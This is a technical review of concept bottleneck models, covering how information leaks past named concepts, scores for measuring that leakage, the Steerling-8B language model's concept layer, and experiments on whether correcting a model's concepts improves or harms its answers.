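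The researchers also tried several other shifts. MixCEM beat both kinds of CEM by up to 20 points when images were shrunk to a quarter of their size and all concepts were corrected. In another test, the model had to judge whether eleven handwritten digits added up to more than a threshold, with five of the digits as its concepts. The researchers then replaced the handwriting with photographs of house numbers. MixCEM led the CEM by about 31 points, this time in ranking accuracy, but the researchers had found it very difficult to get the CEM to perform well on this task.

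Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also repeated the test with shuffled bird backgrounds. MixCEM did best with a quarter of the attributes, but with the full list and no corrections, the plain, hybrid and probabilistic concept models all did better than MixCEM. They suggest that constant concept values keep out background information. This fits the plain and probabilistic models, but background information could still pass through the hybrid model's bypass, so constant values can't be the whole explanation.

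Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few datasets that suit the question poorly. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 of them used the bird data. It lists four faults in that data: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective attributes and no clear practical use for correcting the attributes. It proposes artificial data with a known rule instead, such as pictures of fictional robots that differ in nine body parts. A researcher can leave one foot shape out of training, test on it, and tell whether the model or the data caused a failure.

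### Concept layers in language models

Some software already uses a language model as a concept detector. The model answers a fixed list of questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that this is a concept bottleneck model in which the questions are the concepts.

Such a system is fragile when its rule requires every concept to hold. In one of their benchmarks, a model validates Sudoku boards from 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. If each detector errs independently 1% of the time, the system rejects $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or about 24%, of the valid boards.

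The company Guide Labs instead built a concept layer into the language model itself. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before it predicts a token, the model rebuilds its internal state $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h = k + u + \varepsilon$$

Here $k$ comes from about 33,000 named concepts, $u$ comes from about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The final layer is linear, so the score of each candidate token splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the residual. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output accordingly, without retraining the model.

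The named concepts come from a pipeline called Atlas. It cuts documents into chunks, tags each chunk with topics, merges the tags into a library, and trains an annotator model to label the rest of the text. The discovered concepts are named afterwards, when someone examines them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives British spelling and broken Unicode as examples. The model's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), compares using three and five discovered concepts for every named one. Using five brought no measurable benefit, so the developers kept three.

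The best evidence on how much a concept module reduces performance comes from matched pairs of models. The announcement of that report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), compares models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of training compute. Models with the module had slightly higher loss, and the gap did not grow with scale. Four measures of interpretability improved with scale, including the accuracy of concept detection. Even a constant gap in loss can take more compute to close at larger scales, because loss falls ever more slowly as compute grows.

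Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. The last column, which leaves out the school mathematics test GSM8K, is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
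| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs writes that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. It is ahead of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of GSM8K, and it is slightly behind both on the other six benchmarks. It is also behind LLaDA, which had about the same compute as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B. The models differ in their training data and much else, so these scores can't show whether the concept layer substantially lowers performance.

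The residual can bypass the concept module, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the constraint when it describes the module as "an architectural bottleneck that forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". On held-out text, the concept module accounted for over 84% of the contributions to token scores, which leaves up to 16% for the residual. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes both named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much passes through the concepts that people chose.

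The layer isn't necessarily narrow either. Models of this size usually represent each token with about 4,000 numbers, and 133,000 real-valued concepts could reproduce all of them unless only a few concepts were active at once. Without such a limit, the constraint has to come from training, which rewards the model for activating the concepts that the annotator found in the text. The model does this well, recognising named concepts in held-out text with a ranking accuracy of 96.2%.

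A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objected that this kind of training could make the model look interpretable while the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Because the final layer is linear, deleting a concept removes exactly its contribution to the score, which partly answers the objection. But a concept's activation may still carry information that its label doesn't describe, and the linear layer doesn't explain why the earlier layers activated it. Tests on held-out text that resembles the training data also don't show whether edits to concepts would still work on unfamiliar text, where the residual might behave like the hybrid bird model's 50 extra numbers.

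## Measurements of information that bypasses the named concepts

A concept model can predict every concept correctly and still base its answers on other information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares two soft models trained on computer-drawn scenes, which differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. Both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the answers, so neither measure could distinguish them. When the experimenters gave each model's final predictor the true concept values, the first did as well as a predictor trained on true values from the start, and the second did 67 percentage points worse.

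### How researchers found leakage

In 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found that concept predictions can depend on parts of an image unrelated to the concept. In the same year, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. Sequential models can leak even though their concept network is trained without the answer, because a predicted probability of black wings depends on the lighting, the pose and the rest of the bird as well as the wings. A predictor trained on such probabilities can learn to use this extra information.

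In 2022, Marton Havasi and colleagues traced leakage to two causes, an incomplete concept set and a concept network that is too weak because it predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a bird whose crown and throat are either both black or both white. Two separate probabilities of 0.5 also allow a black crown with a white throat, which might indicate a different species. A jointly trained model can then gain accuracy by using the exact values of the probabilities to encode that the two colors match.

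### Two leakage scores

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals than the true one does. Let $c_i$ be the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the prediction and $y$ the answer, with entropy $H(y)$, the average number of bits needed to specify it. The concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

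and a model's score is the average over its concepts. Take eight photographs of two species:

| Black wings? | Species | Photographs | Predicted probability of black wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | 3 | 0.9 |
| Yes | B | 1 | 0.7 |
| No | A | 1 | 0.3 |
| No | B | 3 | 0.1 |

The species are equally common, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. Knowing whether the wings are black gives 0.19 bits about the species. The four predicted values identify the species completely, so they give 1 bit and the score is 0.81. When the values are rounded to yes or no, every prediction is correct and the score falls to zero.

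The interconcept leakage score compares concepts with each other. The overlap between two of them is their mutual information divided by the geometric mean of their entropies, $r(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$. The score is the amount by which two predictions overlap more than the true concepts do:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

Suppose that black wings and a white breast each occur in half of all birds, independently. The breast prediction is a yes or no that depends only on the breast. The wing prediction takes one of four equally common values, depending on both the wings and the breast. The two predictions share 1 bit of information and have entropies of 2 bits for the wings and 1 bit for the breast, so the score is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Such duplication may help a model by providing a backup when one of the predictions is wrong.

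The researchers checked the scores against the accuracy each model lost when true values replaced its predictions. Across eight datasets, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the interconcept score. An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the representation of another, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82. It also gave hard models scores well above zero.

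The leakage scores allowed possible causes to be tested one at a time. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving the concepts more weight during training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made the models worse at the task. Concepts expressed as raw scores leaked more than concepts expressed as probabilities. When the answer was not a linear function of the concepts, using a single linear layer as the final predictor increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, presumably because the concept network had to do the part of the calculation that the linear layer could not. This may explain why Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less with a linear predictor.

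CEMs pass on a vector for each concept. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so the researchers could not subtract the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a vector. They compared CEMs with one another instead. Task accuracy rose with the information that the vectors contained about the answer, and did not follow concept accuracy. Giving the concepts more weight made the probabilities cleaner, but the vectors then contained more information about other concepts.

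Practising corrections during training also produced a form of leakage. On two of the five datasets, including the bird dataset, the vector selected by a correct intervention contained more information about the answer than the one not selected. When a correction improves such a model's answer, this may be partly because it selected the more informative vector.

### Minimal concept models and their cost

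Almudévar and colleagues tested their argument that concept models have no real bottleneck by leaving some attributes out of the concept list and looking for them in the representation. They trained one small network to guess a hidden attribute $n$ from the true concepts $c$, and another to guess it from the concepts and the representation $z$ together. The improvement, as a share of the attribute's entropy, is

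$$\frac{\hat H(n \mid c) - \hat H(n \mid c, z)}{H(n)}.$$

In Shapes3D, for example, a set of drawings of simple objects, the model had to name the object's shape, and the concept list omitted the floor and wall colours. The table gives this measure and the task accuracy, both in per cent. The minimal model is Almudévar and colleagues' own, with the strongest of three penalties on information beyond the concept.

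| Model | Shapes3D: hidden, accuracy | CIFAR-10: hidden, accuracy | Birds: hidden, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5, 100.0 | 19.8, 72.1 | 3.8, 77.4 |
| Plain concept model | 18.1, 100.0 | 18.5, 73.8 | 3.8, 77.6 |
| CEM | 15.8, 100.0 | 27.2, 73.1 | 3.9, 77.5 |
| Hard autoregressive model | 18.4, 29.7 | 18.2, 68.9 | 3.9, 75.5 |
| Minimal model | 0.0, 30.1 | 17.6, 70.5 | 2.4, 73.5 |

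The Shapes3D results support the argument. The listed concepts alone seem to give about 30% accuracy, and the plain model gets the other 70 points from information not on its list. It also keeps information with no apparent use. The object's orientation was also hidden and did not affect the answer, but the plain model's representation removed 21% of the uncertainty about it, the CEM's removed 41%, and the minimal model's removed none.

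The remedy is much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the hidden information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is hard when the data are varied. The bird images contained little hidden information to remove.

Concept accuracy barely changed in these tests. It fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds and from 98.1% to 97.6% on a set of animals, and stayed at 84.8% on CIFAR-10. Task accuracy fell more, by about four points on the birds. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a fault, because it shows that the model relies less on hidden information. That is reasonable if the aim is a faithful explanation, but a user who mainly wants the right species gets a less accurate model.

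### Hard models that predict concepts together

To address the weak concept network, Havasi and colleagues use a hard autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts one at a time from the image and the concepts already sampled. Once it has sampled "black crown", for example, it can raise the probability of "black throat". The model samples many complete lists of yes-or-no concept values, passes each to the final predictor and averages the resulting predictions.

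Because of the averaging, probabilities still affect the result, but only in a limited way. If "black wings" has a probability of 0.91 for a crow and 0.97 for a blackbird, then 91 of every 100 lists contain a yes for the crow and 97 for the blackbird. The final predictor treats every yes alike, so it can't learn that 0.91 means crow. The difference only changes how much weight its answers for lists with a "no" receive.

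Predicting in a fixed order is slow, and a person may correct concepts in any order, which makes it difficult to update the ones that come earlier. Stochastic concept models avoid the order by drawing all the raw scores together from a bell-shaped distribution that describes which concepts vary together. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses a mixture of $K$ typical profiles instead:

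$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,\big(1 - p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that the image fits profile $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that profile. No one labels the profiles. In the bird model, one profile covers uniformly black birds, including Brewer's blackbird and the American crow, from three families.

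With these methods, a hard model can be at least as accurate as a soft one. On the bird dataset, Park reports accuracies of 67.5% for a soft model, 67.3% for a hard model with independent concepts, 69.2% for the autoregressive model and 72.4% for the mixture. On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 71.5% and the soft model 69.6%. Park also reports that the mixture does not leak, but the mixture learns its concepts and its answer together, so training could in principle still favour concept errors that encode the answer.

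### Hard and soft models on three datasets

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft models, all using the same type of image network and each trained three times. Besides the bird dataset, it used two that label the parts of objects. PartImageNet has 40 parts for 158 classes, and Pascal-Part, reduced to images with a single object, has 89 parts for 20 classes. The table gives task accuracy in per cent.

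| Model | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: autoregressive | 72 | 9 | 58 |
| Hard: stochastic, separate covariance for each image | 73 | 10 | 70 |
| Hard: stochastic, one shared covariance | 73 | 10 | 52 |
| Soft: plain | 70 | 71 | 80 |
| Soft: CEM | 73 | 75 | 81 |
| Soft: minimal | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| Ordinary network | 73 | 77 | 89 |

The bird results are nearly equal because the full list of attributes identifies each species, so hidden information can add little. On Pascal-Part, the hard models score at least ten points lower than the soft ones. An inadequate list of concepts may explain part of that gap, but some hard models were evidently also difficult to train, since the two stochastic models use the same list and differ by 18 points.

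Concept accuracy was between 95% and 99% for every model except the minimal one, which scored only 72% on the birds and 77% on Pascal-Part. This drop is far larger than the one Almudévar and colleagues reported. The two studies differ in their image networks and training settings, and it is unclear which difference matters. The minimal model nevertheless gave more accurate final answers than any other concept model on both datasets, so a correct answer from it is weak evidence that its concepts are right.

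On the concepts-task score, the hard models showed almost no leakage on any dataset. The soft models leaked more, especially on the two datasets with part labels. Hard models also had higher "purity", which Alshami and colleagues calculate by measuring how closely each prediction agrees with a true concept and subtracting the second-best agreement from the best. Purity also depends on the data. If a head and a body always appeared together, perfect predictions of both would match each equally well, and the purity for these concepts would be zero.

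In another test, they deleted concepts from most to least useful for the class and recorded the accuracy after each deletion. On the birds, the area under the accuracy curve was between 0.07 and 0.11 for five of the models and 0.47 for the CEM. The CEM evidently spreads the information about a species over so many vectors that deleting the most useful ones has a limited effect on accuracy. An auditor who reads its most important concepts would therefore learn less about what the answer depends on.

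### Forty parts for 158 classes

PartImageNet is the clearest case of leakage in these experiments. A classifier trained on the true part labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The labels cover eleven groups, such as four-legged animals, snakes and cars, and each group has its own parts. A label such as "quadruped head" is the same for every four-legged animal. If the labels identified only the group, and all classes were equally common, a classifier could do no better than guess the same class for every image in a group. It would be right for 11 of the 158 classes, or 7% of the time. Unequal class sizes and differences in which parts are visible could account for the gap between 7% and 12%.

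The hard models came close to this limit, with 9% to 10%. The soft models reached 71% to 75%, with 98% to 99% of the parts correct. At least 59 of the plain model's 71 points must come from information that the true labels do not contain. For one image, the plain model's explanation might be a quadruped head, body and foot, all correctly identified. This would explain why the prediction was not "snake", but not why it was one four-legged animal rather than another.

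The low accuracy of the hard models shows developers that the list of concepts is inadequate. A soft model does almost as well as an ordinary network, so its accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* recommends training several classifiers on the true concepts before building the model, which lets developers find out sooner. The paper concludes that a task does not suit a concept model if even the most flexible classifier does badly and no further concepts are available.

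Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much information soft models leak. The result on PartImageNet is hard to reconcile with this, because the plain model predicted 99% of the concepts correctly and still relied mostly on leaked information.

### Where the evidence for a concept lies

A model that passes the leakage tests may still recognise a concept from the wrong part of the image. To check this, Alshami and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions that contribute to a prediction, and measured what share of the marks fell inside the annotated region. The six models averaged between 26% and 40% on the birds, 11% and 17% on PartImageNet, and 6% and 7% on Pascal-Part.

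If the marks were spread evenly over the whole image, the score for a part would equal its share of the image area. That share averages about 7% for PartImageNet and 5% for Pascal-Part, based on the areas that the paper lists for all the parts. On Pascal-Part, the maps are therefore hardly better than an even spread. For the birds, the paper lists the areas of whole birds instead of their parts. If the test used those outlines, more than half of the marks lay outside the bird.

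Hard models did no better than soft ones overall, but the test can't reliably rank the models because the results depend on how regions are marked. On the bird images, scores ranged from 53% to 68% with a second marking method and from 22% to 29% with a third. The rankings from the three methods had an average correlation of only 0.16 on the bird images and 0.10 on Pascal-Part.

A test that doesn't depend on such maps uses SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute of a species has been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images, which is below chance, and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. Again, hard models had no clear advantage. Some of the errors may be due to the images being artificial, but Alshami and colleagues think the models have memorised the list of attributes for each species.

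If the concept network recognises the species first and then predicts the attributes that species usually has, those attributes are derived from the species they are supposed to explain. The final predictor then converts them back into the species. The leakage score would be zero, because all the information passes through the named concepts and the predictions match the labels on ordinary photographs. But a user still couldn't learn from the predicted attributes what colour this particular bird's wings are.

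### What a low score can hide

A concepts-task leakage score close to zero doesn't rule out extensive leakage, because the score is an average over single concepts. In PartImageNet, identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes 7.3 bits, and knowing the class's group supplies at most 3.5 of them. If the 40 concepts leaked the remaining 3.8 bits in equal shares without overlap, each would leak only about 0.1 bits. The average score would then be about 0.013, even though the concepts together identified every class.

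Both scores can miss a message encoded in a combination of concepts. The exclusive-or scheme described earlier signals one of 16 values by flipping at most one of fifteen yes-or-no attributes. If the true attributes are independent coin flips and the message is chosen uniformly at random, independently of them, then no single prediction or pair of predictions reveals anything about the message. Both scores are therefore zero, even though all fifteen predictions together reveal the message completely. Nobody has shown that training produces such codes.

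Poorly learned concepts can also hide leakage. Suppose a true concept gives 0.3 bits about the answer, and its prediction keeps 0.1 of them and adds 0.15 bits of other information about the answer. The prediction then gives 0.25 bits in total, which is less than 0.3, so the formula returns zero.

The result also depends on where in the model the experimenter measures. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, the hard autoregressive model retained as much hidden information as the plain one, but its accuracy on Shapes3D was only 30%. They measured the representation before the model turned it into yes-or-no values, so the measurement included hidden information that never reached the final predictor.

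A leakage score can also miss information that bypasses the concepts, which is a more serious error for an auditor than a false alarm. Skirzyński and colleagues describe the energy-based concept model, which uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, until someone corrects a concept, to predict the answer. Its concept predictions could have a leakage score near zero even if the encoding passes extra information to the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on those predictions. Almudévar and colleagues measured the encoding itself on Shapes3D and found that it held slightly more hidden information than an ordinary network's representation (47.1% against 45.5%).

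Information can also be present without being usable. In Skirzyński and colleagues' pictures of robots, the training data covered six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list had no entry for the other four. The robots' classification depended partly on whether their feet were pointed or flat. A small network trained on a CEM's vectors for robots with the unfamiliar foot shapes could recover this with 99% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information. A network trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The CEM's own predictor, which had also learned only from familiar robots, made little use of the information, but a measure of mutual information would count all of it.

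A more direct test, with no need to estimate mutual information, replaces a model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding preserves the yes-or-no answer for every concept, so any change in accuracy comes from losing the exact values. Skirzyński and colleagues applied this test to models whose concepts or labels came from CLIP or a language model. Accuracy generally dropped about as much as when they supplied the true labels, which lowered it from 72% to 54% for a plain model with CLIP's labels. They conclude that the models relied on leakage. Some of the drop may instead occur because a predictor trained only on values like 0.6 and 0.8 responds badly to a 1.

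## Experiments on correcting concepts in models that leak

Most papers on concept models treat leakage as a defect. Almudévar and colleagues, for instance, hold that it makes a model harder to interpret and to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga disputed this in June 2026, and much of the argument since then has been about whether a leaky model's answers improve when a person corrects its concepts.

### The case for some leakage

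As outlined earlier, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an accurate model needs some leakage because concept lists are usually incomplete. Adding concepts is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which ones a future task will need. The aim should therefore be to control leakage instead of eliminating it.

Leakage is benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense, if it meets two conditions. Let $c_i$ be a true concept, $\hat c_i$ its whole representation in the model, $\bar c_i$ the part that a correction overwrites, and $r_i$ the rest. In a hybrid model, $\bar c_i$ is the concept's single number, and the rest consists of the unnamed units in the bypass, which all the concepts share. Write $r$ for all the extra parts together. The first condition is sufficiency:

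$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

This means that the extra parts contain everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts. The second condition is localisation:

$$I(y; \bar c_i \mid r_i, \hat c_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

Here $-i$ stands for all the other concepts. The part that a correction overwrites should add as much about the answer, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the unnamed units held a second copy of "black wings", the named entry would add almost nothing and the condition would fail. (*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses "benign leakage" differently, for a limited amount of input information that its designers deliberately add to fixed concept vectors.)

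Neither condition constrains the predictor $f$, which could ignore the named concepts even if they were perfectly localised. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this and presents benign leakage as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be both accurate and correctable.

### Training with every concept corrected

The proposed remedy is an extra term in the training objective, called the intervention loss. For each training example, the model replaces all its predicted concepts with the true ones, keeps the extra parts, and predicts the answer again:

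$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, r), y)\big]$$

Minimising this loss promotes sufficiency. With the true concepts and $r$ as its input, the lowest error that $f$ can reach, measured as cross-entropy, is the remaining uncertainty about the answer:

$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the model can lower the loss only by increasing the second, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that $f$ can represent the true probabilities and that a correction leaves $r$ intact.

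There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. During training, the true concepts arrive at fixed positions, so it is simpler for $f$ to read them there than for the model to encode them again elsewhere. One experiment that supports this applied the intervention loss to 22 neurons of an ordinary network as if they were concepts, with no training term for predicting attributes. After training, the neurons had an average ranking accuracy of about 81% for their assigned attributes, where guessing would give 50%.

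The main comparison used the bird dataset with 22 of the 112 attributes. The leaky model was a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, and the non-leaky one was an independent concept model, whose predictor learns from true concepts. Both had linear predictors, which made it possible to compare the five largest weights for each species.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept ranking accuracy | Top-5 weights shared with the non-leaky model |
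|---|---|---|---|
| Non-leaky | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 (second training run) |
| Hybrid with intervention loss | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without it | – | – | 2.01 |

Without the intervention loss, correcting the hybrid's concepts hardly changed its accuracy. With the loss, accuracy rose as a program corrected more attributes, and it stayed well above the non-leaky model's. Espinosa Zarlenga found similar results on four other datasets.

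This is good evidence that a model can leak and still benefit from corrections, but weaker evidence that the leakage was necessary because the concept list was incomplete. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the true values of 22 bird attributes, which named 85% of the species correctly. Their hard models, which predicted the same attributes from photographs, reached only 48% to 49%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from mistakes in recognising the attributes, not from gaps in the list, and a better concept network might remove much of it without leakage.

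The argument from incompleteness fits their animal data better. With nine of the 85 attributes, accuracy was 76% using the true attribute values, 68% for hard models, and 92% for models with unnamed units.

The bird labels also flatter corrections, because they are the same for every bird of a species, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

### A correct entry that makes the answer worse

In October, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, showed that the two conditions do not prevent corrections from doing damage. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors, as is Christopher Banerji, who also co-wrote *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They define intervention harm as the change in average loss when a person replaces a set $S$ of predicted concepts with their true values:

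$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

$R_S$ is the average loss after the corrections, and $R_\varnothing$ is the average loss without any. A positive difference $R_S - R_\varnothing$ means that giving the model true information made it worse.

Their theorem rests on a small constructed example, restated here in terms of car repairs. Suppose a model estimates repair bills from photographs. A scratched door costs \$100 and a bent frame costs \$1,000, and each fault occurs independently in half of all cars. The concept list includes the scratch but not the bent frame. The model also has one unnamed unit, which is 1 when either the model has marked the door as scratched or the frame is bent, but not both. The predictor compares this unit with the scratch entry and infers a bent frame if they differ.

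Now take a car with a scratched door and a straight frame, and suppose the model misses the scratch.

| | Scratch entry | Unnamed unit | Inferred frame | Estimated bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | Straight | \$0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | Bent | \$1,100 |

The true bill is \$100. The model's estimate is \$100 too low, and correcting the scratch entry to its true value makes the estimate \$1,000 too high, because the unnamed unit still depends on the old entry. If the model gets the scratch wrong on 1% of cars, correcting every scratch entry multiplies the average squared error by 100.

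Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency nearly holds. Once the true state of the door is known, the unnamed unit gives 0.92 bits of information about the frame, out of a possible 1. Making the concept errors rarer brings this arbitrarily close to 1, and making the frame more expensive increases the harm without limit. This proves the theorem that for any positive shortfall in sufficiency and any amount of harm, there is a model with a smaller shortfall and greater harm.

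The unlimited harm comes from the size of the errors, since the model gets 1% of the bills wrong both before and after the corrections. The intervention loss would also discourage this particular code, because a unit that recorded the state of the frame would give a perfect bill after every correction. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, though Espinosa Zarlenga had not claimed they were, and it leaves open how well the loss works in practice.

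### Correcting some concepts but not all

The intervention loss covers only the case where someone has corrected every concept. Verghese and colleagues call harm from correcting every concept "endpoint harm" and harm from correcting only some "partial harm". Partial correction is more realistic. Participants in a user study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), made two or three corrections on average.

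Partial harm can occur even without leakage. Suppose a model wrongly reports two symptoms, one that counts for a disease and one that counts equally against it. The errors cancel out, so correcting only one makes the answer worse. The model would still do well with both corrected, so the intervention loss would not reveal the problem.

In Skirzyński and colleagues' tests on robot pictures, a plain concept model improved from 83.9% to 95.2% when a perfect corrector fixed at most one concept per robot, but an energy-based model fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. The energy-based model uses its full encoding of the image until someone corrects a concept, so the first correction presumably removed more information than it added.

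To reduce partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after the concepts in $S$ are set to their true values, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The penalty is the increase in loss from correcting $i$, or zero if the loss doesn't increase. Because 50 concepts have $2^{50}$ possible subsets, training samples a few at random for each batch. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

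The first experiments tested both losses on artificial data with five named concepts, which made it possible to check all 32 sets and all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful step. When the answer depended more on concepts outside the named five, correcting all five did more harm, and harmful orders were more common.

For birds, they drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes and trained three hybrids with 32 unnamed units on each list. Unlike Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, this one used attribute labels for individual photographs. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, or paths, and called a path harmful if the average loss at any intermediate step was higher than with no corrections.

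| Training | Harm with all 50 corrected | Largest partial harm | Paths with a harmful step | Accuracy before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extra loss | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| Intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Both losses | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With the intervention loss, correcting every concept no longer did harm, but nine in ten correction paths still included a point where the model did worse than with no correction. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to about half, with almost no effect on accuracy. With both losses, concept predictions were slightly less accurate than with neither.

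The harms are tiny. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 is like that probability falling from 60% to 59.7%. With both losses, it would fall to 59.98%. Verghese and colleagues counted any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful, so the 91.2% figure measures how often harm occurs, not whether a user would notice it.

The benefit is just as small. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 attributes is like raising the probability of the right species from 60% to 60.1%. These hybrids evidently drew most of the information they used from the unnamed units, and attributes labelled photo by photo identify a species less well than a fixed list does. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models in which corrections matter a lot, where both the gains and the harms could be larger.

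This points to a weakness in the monotonic loss, because a model whose output didn't depend on its named concepts at all would have a penalty of zero. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) similarly warns that objectives for minimising harm "can keep the fallback and drop the help", so low harm doesn't show that a radiologist's corrections would improve a diagnosis. The intervention loss is only a partial safeguard, since it rewards the right answer after correction even if that answer comes from the unnamed units.

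Averages over a whole test set also hide how corrections affect individual cases. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections raised accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the previously right answers wrong.

Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not correct concepts in a random order. The order matters a lot. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) needed 43 corrections per bird to halve the error rate when they corrected concepts in random order, but 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about.

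### Letting a correction reach the unnamed units

In the car example, the correction did damage because the unnamed unit stayed the same. Marcou and colleagues designed a model that updates such units too. It draws the raw scores of the named concepts and the unnamed units from one joint bell-shaped distribution, whose covariances describe which scores tend to be wrong together. When a person corrects the concepts, the expected scores of the unnamed units move from $\mu_r$ to

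$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $z_c$ are the concept scores before and after correction, $\Sigma_{cc}$ contains the covariances among the concepts, and $\Sigma_{rc}$ those between the units and the concepts. If an unnamed unit tends to be too high whenever "black crown" is too high, lowering "black crown" also lowers the unit. The covariances can differ from image to image, so in principle such a model could update the unit in the car example correctly.

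With 22 bird attributes and 20 unnamed units, this model was 68% accurate before corrections and over 90% accurate after the program corrected every attribute. It still needed the intervention loss. With 500 unnamed units, corrections left accuracy almost unchanged without this loss, but with it they helped about as much as they did with 20 units. Updating related scores can also introduce errors. On the animal data, the first few corrections made the concept scores slightly less accurate overall. Marcou and colleagues note that the learned covariances may be weak, in which case a correction would barely affect the unnamed units.

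### What the model relied on

Several leaky models clearly gave better answers after their concepts were corrected, which settles one part of the dispute. The experiments do not show whether an inspector can know what such a model relied on.

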